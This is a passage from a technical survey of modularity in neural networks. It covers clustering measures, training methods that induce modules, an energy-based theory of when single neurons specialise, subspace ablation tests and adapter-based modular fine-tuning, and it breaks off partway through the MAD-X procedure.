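Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things. To check, they built a dataset of images that each showed two digits side by side. The network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process each half separately before combining the results. The pruned networks scored 8.46 on average, against 9.18 for their shuffles, and all five scored lower than every shuffle. When both halves always showed the same digit, the averages were closer, at 8.92 and 9.04, and only three of the five networks scored lower than every shuffle. The researchers also expected extra clustering from a dataset that mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines, but networks trained on it scored between those trained on digits alone and those trained on lines alone.

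### Whether the clusters have jobs

The 2020 version also tested what clusters do by disabling parts of them. The researchers divided a network trained on Fashion-MNIST with dropout into ten clusters, then disabled the part of each cluster that lay in a single layer. They called a part important if it held at least 5% of the layer's neurons and if disabling it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than disabling any of 100 random sets of neurons of the same size did. Some parts met these criteria, but many were too small or had little effect on accuracy.

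This is weak evidence of specialisation because the researchers measured only overall accuracy, and a part can matter a great deal without having a different function from its neighbours. To show separate functions, they would have needed a double dissociation between classes.

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a follow-up, tests whether clusters are more coherent than random groups of neurons. The results vary with the network and the test. In a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, clusters based on weights did not differ significantly from random groups on either of two measures. In a VGG trained on CIFAR-10, whole-network clusters based on activations scored 1.33 on a visualisation measure where higher means more coherent, while the corresponding clusters based on weights scored 0.87.

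Grouping neurons by their activity is difficult because two neurons can respond to similar inputs but have different effects. Suppose two neurons both respond to a closed loop at the top of a digit, but one raises the score for 8 and the other for 9. Whether they belong in the same group depends on whether the analyst looks at inputs or outputs.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found that this happens throughout a network. They trained 270 MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy, and grouped the neurons of each layer by maximising Q. They measured the similarity of two neurons in four ways, each with and without rescaling, making eight measures in total. Two of the four concern inputs: whether the neurons' activations vary together across images, and whether the same small changes to an image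 affect both. The other two concern outputs: whether the neurons push the network's outputs in similar directions, and whether the effect of one on the loss depends on the activity of the other.

The input-based measures largely agreed with one another about which neurons belong together, and so did the output-based ones. But the two families agreed little with each other, even within the same layer of the same network. Training did not create this mismatch, which was slightly larger in 500 untrained networks. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST may not have a good modular solution, so the two kinds of cluster might match better on a task with clearer parts. Still, a claim that a cluster "has a function" needs to specify whether the function concerns inputs or outputs.

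Lange and colleagues found that dropout raised Q more than any other change to training, while the number of clusters hardly moved. They had expected dropout to reduce clustering by spreading functions over many neurons. They infer that it makes neurons within a cluster behave like near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can stand in when another is switched off. This may explain why Filan and colleagues' networks clustered better with dropout. When a cluster consists of near-copies, a good clustering score indicates redundancy rather than a division of labour.

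### Training clusters directly

If ordinary training produces only weak clusters, a researcher can try to strengthen them by changing the starting weights. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, multiplied the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and all the others by 0.6, then trained as usual. On MNIST, the pruned networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 from ordinary starting weights, and accuracy barely changed. The method did much less for convolutional networks. Because the tags were random, a well-separated cluster can come from the starting weights without reflecting any division in the task.

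In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues rewarded clustering throughout training. Their measure, C, is the sum of the squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all squared weights in a layer. Squaring gives large weights more influence, so in the four-neuron example C is (9 + 9)/(9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9, although only 75% of the unsquared link strength lies inside the clusters. With k equal clusters, a layer with no structure would have a C of about 1/k.

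By this measure, ordinary networks are highly enmeshed. Golechha and colleagues adapted spectral clustering to single layers and found that two clusters in a CIFAR-10 classifier reached a C of only 0.6, where chance is 0.5. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.60 with two clusters and 0.24 with four, which is slightly below chance. They then trained or fine-tuned networks to minimise

L = L_CE − λC

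where L_CE is the usual prediction error and λ sets how much clustering counts. The network can lower this loss by shrinking the weights between clusters. Two passes of fine-tuning took Pythia-70m from 0.24 to 0.97.

Golechha and colleagues set much of the structure themselves. They chose four clusters, a number they call arbitrary, and cut each layer into four equal blocks of consecutive neurons. Starting from clusters found by the algorithm instead gave a small advantage that did not last through training. Because the blocks are set in advance, they contain the same neurons in every run, so a test of stability would have to check whether each block performs the same function each time.

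Golechha and colleagues measured specialisation by running each network with one cluster switched off, and with all but one switched off. In the clustered CIFAR-10 classifier, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the ordinary classifier also specialised in particular classes. They also fine-tuned Gemma, a Google language model, on chemistry questions. Its clusters hardly specialised by type of question, with or without the clustering term, and the clustered model performed worse. The evidence from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, is hard to use because the main text and an appendix give opposite interpretations of the same chart.

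The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers removed connections that did not contribute and counted the remaining parameters. The ordinary classifier's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than the clustered one's. Deleting the links between clusters can't directly account for this, since by the researchers' count those links made up only 0.37% of the network's parameters. An analyst has less to search in a smaller circuit, but the remaining parts are no easier to name.

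An earlier version of the paper was titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, but the later version has a neutral title and concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". The later claim fits the evidence better, because the clustering term separated the connections into modules almost perfectly but did not separate the modules' jobs in the same way.

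### Making long connections expensive

A designer can give neurons positions and penalize long connections instead of fixing the clusters in advance. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) conjecture that artificial networks are less modular than brains because a neuron's position within its layer doesn't affect the network, whereas longer connections in a brain take more energy and space.

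Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, lays the neurons out on a plane, with each layer in a row. Leaving aside a similar charge for biases, it minimises

L = L_pred + λ Σ d|w|

where L_pred is the prediction error, w is a weight and d is the distance between the two neurons it connects. A weight survives only if it reduces the error by enough to justify its size and length. Gradient descent can get stuck with useful neurons in awkward places, so every 200 steps the computer takes the neurons with the largest total weights and tries exchanging each with others in its layer. It keeps the exchange that lowers the connection cost most.

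In one test, a network was trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. The two formulas share no inputs, and the trained network split into two separate parts, one for each formula. Liu and colleagues had not specified the number of parts. Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. On two other formulas, the error rose roughly eightfold and elevenfold, though from very low levels.

Modules with separate connections did not always have separate functions. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59, so that sums wrap around as on a clock, formed three parallel modules. Removing one of them cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which one. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting for error correction, but a majority vote among three should usually still give the right answer when one voter is removed. The modules seem to supply different parts of a single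 answer, and the network needs all three to add accurately.

The modules in this task were also only partly stable. When Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights, the modules mostly stayed in the same positions, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output changed considerably. New seeds produced various module patterns, though some features recurred, such as a tree-like shape and, in most runs, an odd number of modules. An analyst who had explained one network would know roughly what to look for in the next, but would have to identify its modules again.

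### Modules for moving along an axis

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applied the distance penalty to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agents moved through small grids to reach a goal or a particular key, in some cases while avoiding three moving obstacles. The network that chose their actions had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The penalty on each weight w was log(1 + d|w|), where d is the connection's length with a small adjustment. At equal distances, one large weight adds less to the penalty than two weights half its size, which pushes the network towards fewer connections.

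As Soligo and colleagues raised the penalty, the networks separated into modules for different directions of movement. In a three-dimensional grid, the coordinates for each axis were grouped with the actions that move the agent along that axis. Their encoding of the grid helped, because it gave the network each object's position relative to the agent as separate coordinates. A network working from raw pixels would have had to learn the axes first.

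To find the modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues started with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for a high Q and chooses the number of groups itself. It tended to split modules between layers, so they merged neighbouring groups whenever this improved the sum of two scores. The first score is the share of a module's weights that stay inside it, averaged over modules. The second is how well the groups agree with groups based on correlated activations. Neurons therefore had to belong together by activity as well as by wiring, which clustering on weights alone does not require.

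They then tested what the modules did by changing their weights. Setting every weight in one module to −50, which in effect disables it, cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one agent. Disabling a module in a second agent the same way cut up and down moves by 95%. In a third agent, trained with a weaker penalty, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91%, while disabling another cut left and right moves by only 42%. Reversing the signs of a module's weights did more harm than disabling it, because the agent then moved the wrong way. For up and down moves in the second agent, the ratio of successes to failures was 37:1 before any change, 9:1 with the module disabled, and 1:103 with its signs reversed.

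These are the best matches between wiring and function among the trained clusters so far, but the tasks divide very neatly and the detailed tests cover only a few example networks. The average scores for separation and agreement over ten runs rose with the penalty. At the point where modules appeared, the success rate fell by 11.4% with moving obstacles and 12.5% in the three-dimensional version, but by only 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer, and the final networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters. The designer still chose the layout and the penalty strength, which determined how separate the modules became.

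### Noise that discourages mixing

Modular connections can also emerge without the layout. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) added random noise to the neurons during training. Their network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and each output was a different nonlinear function of just one input. The ideal solution has four separate channels, but a network can also mix the inputs and unmix them later.

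The noise had variance σ²|h|^α, where h is the neuron's activation and α controls how the noise grows with activity. With α = 0, every neuron got the same amount of noise and the network stayed mixed. Four channels formed with α = 1, which matches the Poisson statistics of some biological neurons, and with α = 2. Qian and colleagues counted the channels from the eigenvalues of a similarity graph, which has one eigenvalue near zero for each separate group. The largest jump between successive eigenvalues came after the fourth, which indicates four groups without the analyst having to choose the number.

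A short calculation partly explains this result. Noise in a neuron passes through each outgoing weight w and adds an expected squared error of σ²w²|h|^α. If α = 0, this is an ordinary penalty on squared weights, which does not favour separate channels over mixed ones. If α = 2, the penalty also depends on each neuron's activity, h. When Qian and colleagues removed the noise and added the sum of w²h² to the loss, the same four channels appeared. Penalising activity alone, much like a penalty on energy use, also separated the channels but left some neurons permanently inactive.

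Activity-dependent noise alone is not enough. A linear network, with no ReLU or similar function, stayed mixed even with α = 2. This can happen because separating the variables may not reduce the error from noise. In the earlier example, where two neurons hold a + b and a − b, the noise adds σ²(a² + b²) to the total squared error, the same amount as when one neuron holds a and the other holds b. Activation functions that level off for large inputs also weakened the effect.

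Dropout is a special case of this noise. Switching a neuron off with probability p is like adding noise with variance ph², which corresponds to α = 2. Qian and colleagues found that dropout with p = 0.05 also produced modular wiring, so Lange and colleagues' near-copies may explain only part of dropout's effect. Both accounts could be right, since Qian and colleagues' task has four separate parts and MNIST has no obvious ones.

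The regulariser could also find channels that were not present in the inputs. When the task required the network to blend two inputs before applying the functions, the first layer blended them and the later layers kept four separate channels. When the task required blending at the end, the last layer did it. In such cases, the division that the task requires recurs, rather than any particular set of neurons.

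The method needs a lot of data. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs examples in which that input changes, and it needs them for every input across the whole range of the others. Qian and colleagues estimate that a task with D inputs requires roughly D·m^D examples, where m is the number needed for a single input, and their experiments also showed exponential growth. If m were 10, the estimate would be about 40,000 examples for four inputs and 800 million for eight. A learner given the correct pairing of inputs and outputs from the start could treat the task as D separate problems and would need only about m examples.

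## When single neurons specialise, and when modules are hidden from them

Penalising long connections can keep different computations separate, and so can noise that grows with activity. But many neurons in brains and artificial networks respond to combinations of variables, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when it takes less energy for each neuron to represent a single variable. In the simple networks they analysed, this depends mainly on which extreme values of the variables occur together in the data.

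### The price of a mixed neuron

Dorrell and colleagues study a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its input in a set of neurons and then reconstructs the input from them, using only multiplication and addition. The input is a list of sources, s, which are the variables that describe each example. The neurons' activities, z, must satisfy

z = W_in s + b_in,  s = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0

Here W_in and W_out are weights, and b_in and b_out are biases, constants that don't depend on the input. Activities can't be negative, just as a biological neuron can't fire a negative number of times. Many networks meet these conditions, and the theory concerns the one with the lowest energy cost:

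average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

The symbol ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries, and λ sets how much the weights count. The representation is modular if each neuron depends on at most one source.

Consider a neuron that mixes two sources, with activity w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b. The alternative is to split it into two neurons, with activities w₁s₁ + b′ and w₂s₂ + b″. Suppose the sources are uncorrelated and each averages zero. The average squared activity of the mixed neuron is then

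w₁²⟨s₁²⟩ + w₂²⟨s₂²⟩ + b²

where ⟨ ⟩ means the average over the data. The two separate neurons together cost the same first two terms plus b′² + b″². Mixing is therefore cheaper when

b² < b′² + b″²

Each bias has to be just large enough to keep its neuron's activity from going negative. So b′ is minus the lowest value of w₁s₁, b″ is minus the lowest value of w₂s₂, and b is minus the lowest value of the sum w₁s₁ + w₂s₂.

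Suppose both sources range from −1 to 1 and both weights are 1. The separate neurons each need a bias of 1, so their total squared-bias penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If some example has both sources at −1, the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2 and its penalty is 4, so separating the sources is better. If the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2 and its penalty is 1.44, so mixing them is better. The two penalties are equal when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

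One mixed neuron can't fully replace two separate ones, because the sum of two sources doesn't determine both. The comparison between them applies to a small part of a larger code. Dorrell and colleagues start with a modular representation and move a little of each source's encoding into a new, weakly active mixed neuron. If the inequality favours mixing, the activity energy falls. The weight energy barely changes, because a modular code already minimises it for a given strength of encoding. The modular code therefore can't be the best one. If no mixture uses less energy, splitting any mixed neuron saves energy, and the best code is modular. The value of λ doesn't affect which case applies.

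### An ellipse inside the data

The full theorem allows any number of sources, with or without correlations. Let s̄ be the sources after subtracting their averages, with signs flipped where necessary so that each source's lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best representation is modular if and only if every set of weights w that mixes sources satisfies

(min w·s̄)² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k ⟨s̄_j s̄_k⟩ > Σ_j (w_j min s̄_j)²

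The left side is the mixed neuron's squared bias plus the effect of correlations, and the right side is the sum of the separate neurons' squared biases. If even one mixture breaks the inequality, the best code contains some mixed neurons.

With two sources, the condition can be drawn. Plot each example as a point and stretch a rubber band around all of them, which gives the convex hull. The same data define an ellipse, whose extent along each axis depends on that source's lowest value and whose tilt depends on the correlation. The best code is modular if and only if the rubber band encloses the ellipse. (With some strongly correlated data the curve is not a closed ellipse, and the best code is always mixed.)

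In the example above, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, and a full square of data from −1 to 1 encloses it. Removing every point with s₁ + s₂ below −1.2 leaves the hull with an edge about 0.85 from the centre, which cuts into the circle. This assumes that the remaining points still average zero and are uncorrelated.

An earlier theory covered only statistically independent sources, for which knowing one gives no information about another. Dorrell and colleagues show that a weaker condition, range independence, is enough. Two sources are range independent if every combination of their extreme values occurs, however rarely.

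Suppose two sources take only the values −1 and 1 and agree in 95% of examples. The two kinds of agreement are equally common, as are the two kinds of disagreement. A neuron that encodes the difference between the sources still needs a bias of 2, so its average squared activity is 0.2 + 4 = 4.2. For a neuron that encodes their sum, the figure is 3.8 + 4 = 7.8. Two neurons that each encode one source have a lower total, 2 + 2 = 4. Separate neurons therefore use the least activity even though the sources are highly dependent, because all four combinations of values occur in the data.

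Dorrell and colleagues tested how sharp the boundary is by comparing two datasets that differed by one example. With that example, the hull enclosed the ellipse and every neuron in the optimised network represented only one source. Without it, part of the ellipse lay outside the hull and some neurons mixed both sources. They also generated many other datasets and measured how far the most mixed neuron's weights pointed away from the nearest source. Their inequalities correctly predicted which networks would be modular, but a measure of statistical dependence did not.

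### Cutting corners in nonlinear networks

The theorem covers only linear networks, so Dorrell and colleagues ran experiments to check whether missing corners also matter in nonlinear ones. In one task, the network received a 9-by-9 image with a single pixel switched on. It had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel ("where") and which of nine positions the pixel occupied within that region ("what"). The hidden layer had 25 neurons with ReLUs, which prevent negative activity, and training penalised both activity and weights. When all combinations of "what" and "where" were equally common, the hidden neurons split into two groups, one for each output. Without the constraints, the neurons mixed the two.

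The researchers then removed combinations from the training data. Mixing increased as they removed more from one corner of the 9-by-9 table of "what" and "where" values. Repeating examples along the diagonal, which adds correlation but leaves the corners in place, had less effect at the same level of statistical dependence. Removing examples from the diagonal did not cause mixing, even when this took one example from each corner.

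Removing a single corner example did not break modularity here, which fits the linear calculation. After subtracting its mean, each output ranges from −4 to 4. Without the extreme corner, the lowest sum of the two outputs is still about −7, and its square, about 49, is far above 4² + 4² = 32.

A nonlinear autoencoder with three sources showed the same pattern, as did an autoencoder for computer-generated images that varied in six ways. The image network restricted each hidden variable to ten values and didn't use the theory's exact constraints. Its result suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the details of those constraints, but it doesn't extend the theorem.

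### Rhythms, rewards and grid cells

Recurrent networks provide another test because their sources change together over time. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to produce two waves of different frequencies. If one wave is twice as fast as the other, cos t + cos 2t never falls below −1.125. A mixed neuron has a squared bias of about 1.27, compared with 2 for separate neurons, so mixing saves energy. If the frequencies are in the ratio 3 to 2, cos 2t + cos 3t falls to about −1.63, so a mixed neuron has a squared bias of about 2.67 and uses more energy than separate neurons.

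The trained networks mixed the waves when one frequency was a whole-number multiple of the other and separated them otherwise. Dorrell and colleagues proved this for whole-number multiples and for irrational ratios, assuming the task runs forever and the weight penalty is large enough. For other ratios, they have simulations and a partial proof. Recurrent networks with ReLUs gave the same results on a related task.

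The theory may also explain why two 2019 experiments on grid cells had different results. These neurons in the entorhinal cortex fire when an animal is at any point on a regular lattice of positions. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the lattice but left the cells representing only position. Boccara and colleagues found that the lattice warped towards rewards, so the cells represented a mixture of position and reward. Position and reward were statistically dependent in both experiments, but Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward locations fixed during each day, which ruled out some combinations. Butler and colleagues alternated specific reward locations with periods of randomly placed rewards, which made all combinations possible.

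Dorrell and colleagues reproduced this contrast in linear recurrent networks that tracked their own position and their displacement from a reward. The reward was placed at random in some simulated rooms and in one of two fixed positions in the others. The networks used separate neurons for position and reward unless every room used the fixed positions. This plausibly explains existing recordings, but new animal experiments that varied the missing combinations would be a stronger test.

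Some specialised neurons may appear to have mixed selectivity because the analyst has omitted the variable they encode. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but range independent, and each neuron represented a single object. When they analysed the neurons using only two of the objects' positions, the neurons for the third object seemed to respond to both, because all three positions were correlated.

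### Limits of the energy argument

The result depends heavily on the nonnegative activities and the energy penalties, which the researcher imposes. Without the nonnegativity constraint, biases wouldn't need to cancel negative values and the argument above would fail. ReLUs and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, resemble these constraints, but ordinary training usually has no direct penalty on activity. The theory also assumes that each source is a single number. For other ways of measuring activity, and for sources with several dimensions, Dorrell and colleagues prove only that range independence is generally sufficient for a modular code, not that it is necessary.

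The network also receives the sources already separated, which is rarely true of real inputs. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the ellipse test to inputs that are linear mixtures of the sources. The mixture changes the ellipse, because the weight penalty now favours encoding sources together if the inputs encode them in similar directions. This can make a mixed code optimal for data that would otherwise produce a modular one, or the reverse. For these networks, the range of each source isn't enough to predict whether the neurons will specialise.

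Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, reach a similar conclusion for classification. They assume that the variables behind the data are nonnegative and usually small, and that the network has exactly as many neurons as variables. Under these and some further conditions, nonnegative activity and an energy constraint make each neuron represent one variable. In experiments with ten random seeds, networks with and without a final ReLU contained almost the same linear information about the variables, but only those with the ReLU aligned single neurons with single variables. This alignment developed slowly, and only for data that fitted the assumptions.

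### When one example changes the modules

The experiment with a single missing example shows that a module can appear or disappear when the data sample changes. Suppose the best code is modular only if the data include a particular corner, and that corner occurs in 1% of cases. A random sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of missing it. Two such samples would therefore lead to different kinds of code, one modular and one not, almost half the time. With 1,000 examples each, both samples would almost certainly include the corner.

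The theory is extremely sensitive to rare combinations partly because it assumes perfect reconstruction. A real network might do better to reconstruct a rare example badly than to change the code for every other example, so a rare combination can have almost no influence in practice. Dorrell and colleagues showed this with four examples at the corners of a square, one of which occurred only 1% of the time. With a large penalty on reconstruction errors, the network represented all four correctly and was modular. With a smaller penalty, it reconstructed them less accurately and mixed the sources.

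A separate test of stability is whether different trained networks contain the same modules. *Convex Efficient Coding* gives conditions under which every optimal representation with the same pattern of similarities between examples contains the same neurons, possibly in a different order. Roughly, the neurons' activities must fill enough of the space of possible combinations that any rotation would make some activity negative. This is a rare theoretical reason to expect single-neuron modules to recur across separately trained networks. But it applies only to networks that reach an optimum, and most of the supporting mathematics assumes more neurons than training examples.

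### Modules as directions instead of neurons

Even when the theory predicts mixed neurons, a suitable change of coordinates would separate the sources, because the autoencoder can still reconstruct each one with a linear calculation. Saha and colleagues use this idea to test for modules, first among single neurons and then among combinations of neurons.

The test transforms a layer's activities, h, into z = Qh and divides z into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B and one for everything else. It has three levels, depending on what kind of matrix Q is.

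- At the level of neurons, Q only reorders them, so each function must have its own neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, Q is a rotation, so each function can have its own set of perpendicular directions.
- At the linear level, Q is any invertible matrix with a limit on how unevenly it stretches space, so the directions no longer have to be perpendicular.

The earlier pair of neurons, holding a + b and a − b, first passes at the second level, because separating a from b takes a 45-degree rotation. If the neurons instead hold a and a + b, no rotation can separate a from b, because changing a and changing b move the activity in directions that aren't perpendicular. An invertible matrix can still recover b by subtracting the first neuron's value from the second's.

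Saha and colleagues train Q so that a simple readout can perform task A from one block and task B from the other. They then run the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step and convert the result back into neuron activities. They score the outcome with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂))

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task each ablation should impair, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops on the task it should spare. The index is positive only if the smaller of S₁ and S₂ exceeds the larger of C₁ and C₂.

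One network had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a signal. Across ten trained versions, accuracy on each task averaged 87.2%. Removing the motion block cut motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Removing the colour block cut colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The average falls give an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. That is high for this task, because guessing between the two answers is right half the time, so the index can reach only about 0.37. At the level of neurons or rotations, the index was close to zero.

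These networks also show that activity can contain information the network doesn't use. A standard method found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals well, but removing them lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The modules that mattered for accuracy had about 15 dimensions each. Predicting a variable from activity is therefore weaker evidence of a module than showing that the network fails when the module is removed.

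### Networks that seemed to lack modules

Saha and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks. They first compared two tasks that have little in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that always gives positive outputs, and others used tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1.

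| How the modules are defined | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces under a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The researchers had selected neurons by comparing how much each one's activity varied in the two tasks. Searching for a better selection raised the tanh score only to 0.08. These results support earlier work that found no clear clusters of specialised neurons in tanh networks. But they also show that much of the computation for one task can fail while the other task's computation still works.

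The contrast fits the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, since neurons specialised when their activity couldn't be negative. But it isn't a clean test, because tanh also differs from softplus in levelling off at both ends instead of one.

The method didn't separate tasks that share a computation. Saha and colleagues compared the task of choosing the stronger stimulus with a version that had a delay between stimuli, and with one that required the network to ignore a second set of stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings tested, the linear map scored no more than 0.052 on either pair in either kind of network. These low scores show that the method doesn't divide every pair of tasks.

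### Content, style, grammar and meaning

For pretrained image and language models, Saha and colleagues trained Q on pairs of examples. To separate the content of an image from its style, they rendered 800 photographs in 800 artistic styles. One block learned to give similar values to the same scene in different styles, and the other learned to give similar values to different scenes in the same style. For language, one block learned from paraphrases, and the other learned from sentences that a language model had written with the same grammar but different words.

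They then checked which new examples lay close together in each block. The image scores below are ratios for Swin-Base, an image transformer. A style score of 16.1 means that an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16.1 times as often as those in the content block. The language scores are for GPT-2 XL and compare how often each block's nearest neighbour was of the intended kind. A language score of 0 means the two blocks did equally well, and 1 is the maximum.

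| Map | Style | Content | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Bounded linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Most of the other image models showed the same pattern, but in the ResNets even the linear map barely separated content and style. In Pythia 410M, a smaller language model, grammar and meaning were already slightly separate at the level of neurons.

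These results are weaker evidence for modules than the recurrent-network results. The abstract describes both pairs as separating under ablation, but the tests measured retrieval. Saha and colleagues suggest ablation as a next step, for example to check whether removing the content block impairs object recognition but spares judgements of texture. People also chose the two functions and the example pairs that defined them. A paraphrase often repeats words from the original sentence, so the "meaning" block may partly represent vocabulary.

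### Finding modules or making them

A map with enough freedom can produce structure that a network doesn't use. Learned weight masks raise the same concern, since a mask can make even an untrained network perform a task. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a common test in which an analyst maps a network's activity to the steps of a proposed algorithm, changes one step and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that if the map can take any form, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs. In one experiment, their nonlinear maps scored 100% on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

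Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this particular result, and Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check whether their linear maps were still too flexible. In the motion-and-colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched space by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Shuffling the content and style labels of images also reduced the scores to about chance. The researchers also tried to separate the content of digit images from the digit's category. The method failed, as expected, because content already determines the category.

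The controls make it unlikely that the linear map can produce a division for arbitrary labels. They don't show that training created the division, because none of them applies the method to an untrained network. Colour and texture may already be partly separable from shape in the image, and a random network could preserve that separation. The limit on stretching was also loose in some image experiments, where the map stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. Saha and colleagues also found good separation at much lower ratios, so the results don't depend on these extreme maps.

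A clean double dissociation may also arise without separate modules. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used simulated damage to neural networks to challenge the inference from selective impairments to separate components. In the networks Saha and colleagues studied, tasks share some processing even when the dissociation is strong. Removing the remainder from the motion-and-colour networks lowered accuracy to about 72% on both tasks, so each task also depended on activity outside its own block. The blocks are better evidence of partly separable computations than of two self-contained modules.

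The analyst has to name both functions and choose the size of each block before the search begins. The search depends on its settings and can end in different solutions. Saha and colleagues keep the solution that scores best on a related measure of separation. The motion and colour tasks separated consistently across ten trained networks, which is good evidence that this kind of division recurs. A separate test is needed to show whether repeated searches of one network return the same directions, because different directions could have similar scores.

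## Adding modules to a finished model

Engineers can add new modules to a trained model instead of searching it for existing ones. They freeze the model's weights, add a small set of new weights and train only those. The new module has a clear boundary because the engineers chose where to add it, and removing it restores the original model exactly. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) surveys these methods.

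### Four choices

In this survey's scheme, a designer makes four choices: how each module computes, how to route inputs to modules, how to combine the selected modules, and when to train them. The first three fit into one recipe:

α = r(x, t),  hⱼ = f(x; θ, φⱼ),  y = g(α, h₁, h₂, …)

The router r takes the input x, and perhaps a task label t, and gives each module j a score αⱼ. Each module uses its own weights φⱼ and the original weights θ to produce an output hⱼ. The function g then combines these outputs. It may average them according to their scores, or use attention to weight them by relevance. Designers can also stack modules, so that one module's output becomes the next one's input, or average the modules' weights before running them. Averaging weights gives the same result as averaging outputs only if the modules are linear.

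Designers can train modules together with the rest of the model, as in mixture-of-experts pretraining, or add one for each new task in a sequence. With large pretrained models, they most often add modules after the main training ends.

### Three ways to alter a layer

Let f_θ(x) be the output of an original layer. A module can change the layer's parameters:

f′(x) = f_{θ+φ}(x)

In sparse fine-tuning, φ is a list of weight differences, nearly all of them zero. Engineers fine-tune the model once to find which weights change most, then train only those. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + λBA, where λ is a fixed scale and A and B are narrow matrices. A reduces the layer's input to a few numbers, and B expands them to the size of the layer's output. The rank, r, is how many numbers A produces.

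A module can also extend the layer's input:

f′(x) = f_θ([φ, x])

The brackets mean that φ and x are joined end to end, as with a written prompt. Prefix tuning learns the added vectors directly by gradient descent and inserts them into the attention of every layer, where the model can attend to them as if they were extra tokens. These methods add very few parameters, but they lengthen the input and tend to need a large model to work well.

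Finally, a module can process the layer's output:

f′(x) = f_φ(f_θ(x))

The usual example is an adapter layer, which computes h + U·ReLU(Dh), where h is the original output, D reduces its number of dimensions and U restores them. Adapter layers often perform best, but they add computation every time the model runs. A LoRA module adds none if the engineer adds its weight update, BA, to the original weight matrix, W, beforehand.

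These three methods are more similar than their formulas make them look. For a linear layer, (W + V)x = Wx + Vx, so adding V to the weights is the same as adding Vx to the output. *Modular Deep Learning* extends an earlier argument to show that all three can be written roughly as f_θ(x) + f_φ(x). With prefixes, the sum becomes a weighted average whose weights depend on the input.

### The size of one adapter

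Ponti, Sordoni and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning*, attached LoRA modules of rank 16 to BART Large, an older language model with 24 layers and about 400 million weights. Each attention matrix in the model has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights, and the A and B added to it have 2 × 1,024 × 16 = 32,768 together, about 3% as many. They adapted four matrices in each layer, so a complete adapter has 24 × 4 × 32,768 = 3,145,728 weights, about 0.8% of the model, and a hundred adapters take up less space than a second copy of BART Large.

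The saving comes with a restriction. Each product BA can change its matrix's output along only 16 directions out of 1,024.

### Swapping English for Quechua

With fixed routing, people decide in advance which modules handle which inputs, using labels such as the language or the task. Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, used it to run tasks in languages for which they had no labelled examples. They started with XLM-R Base, a model with 270 million weights pretrained on 100 languages. To find names of people and places in Quechua text, the procedure is:

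1. Train one language adapter on English Wikipedia and another on Quechua Wikipedia. In both cases the model has to guess hidden words, so nobody needs to label anything.
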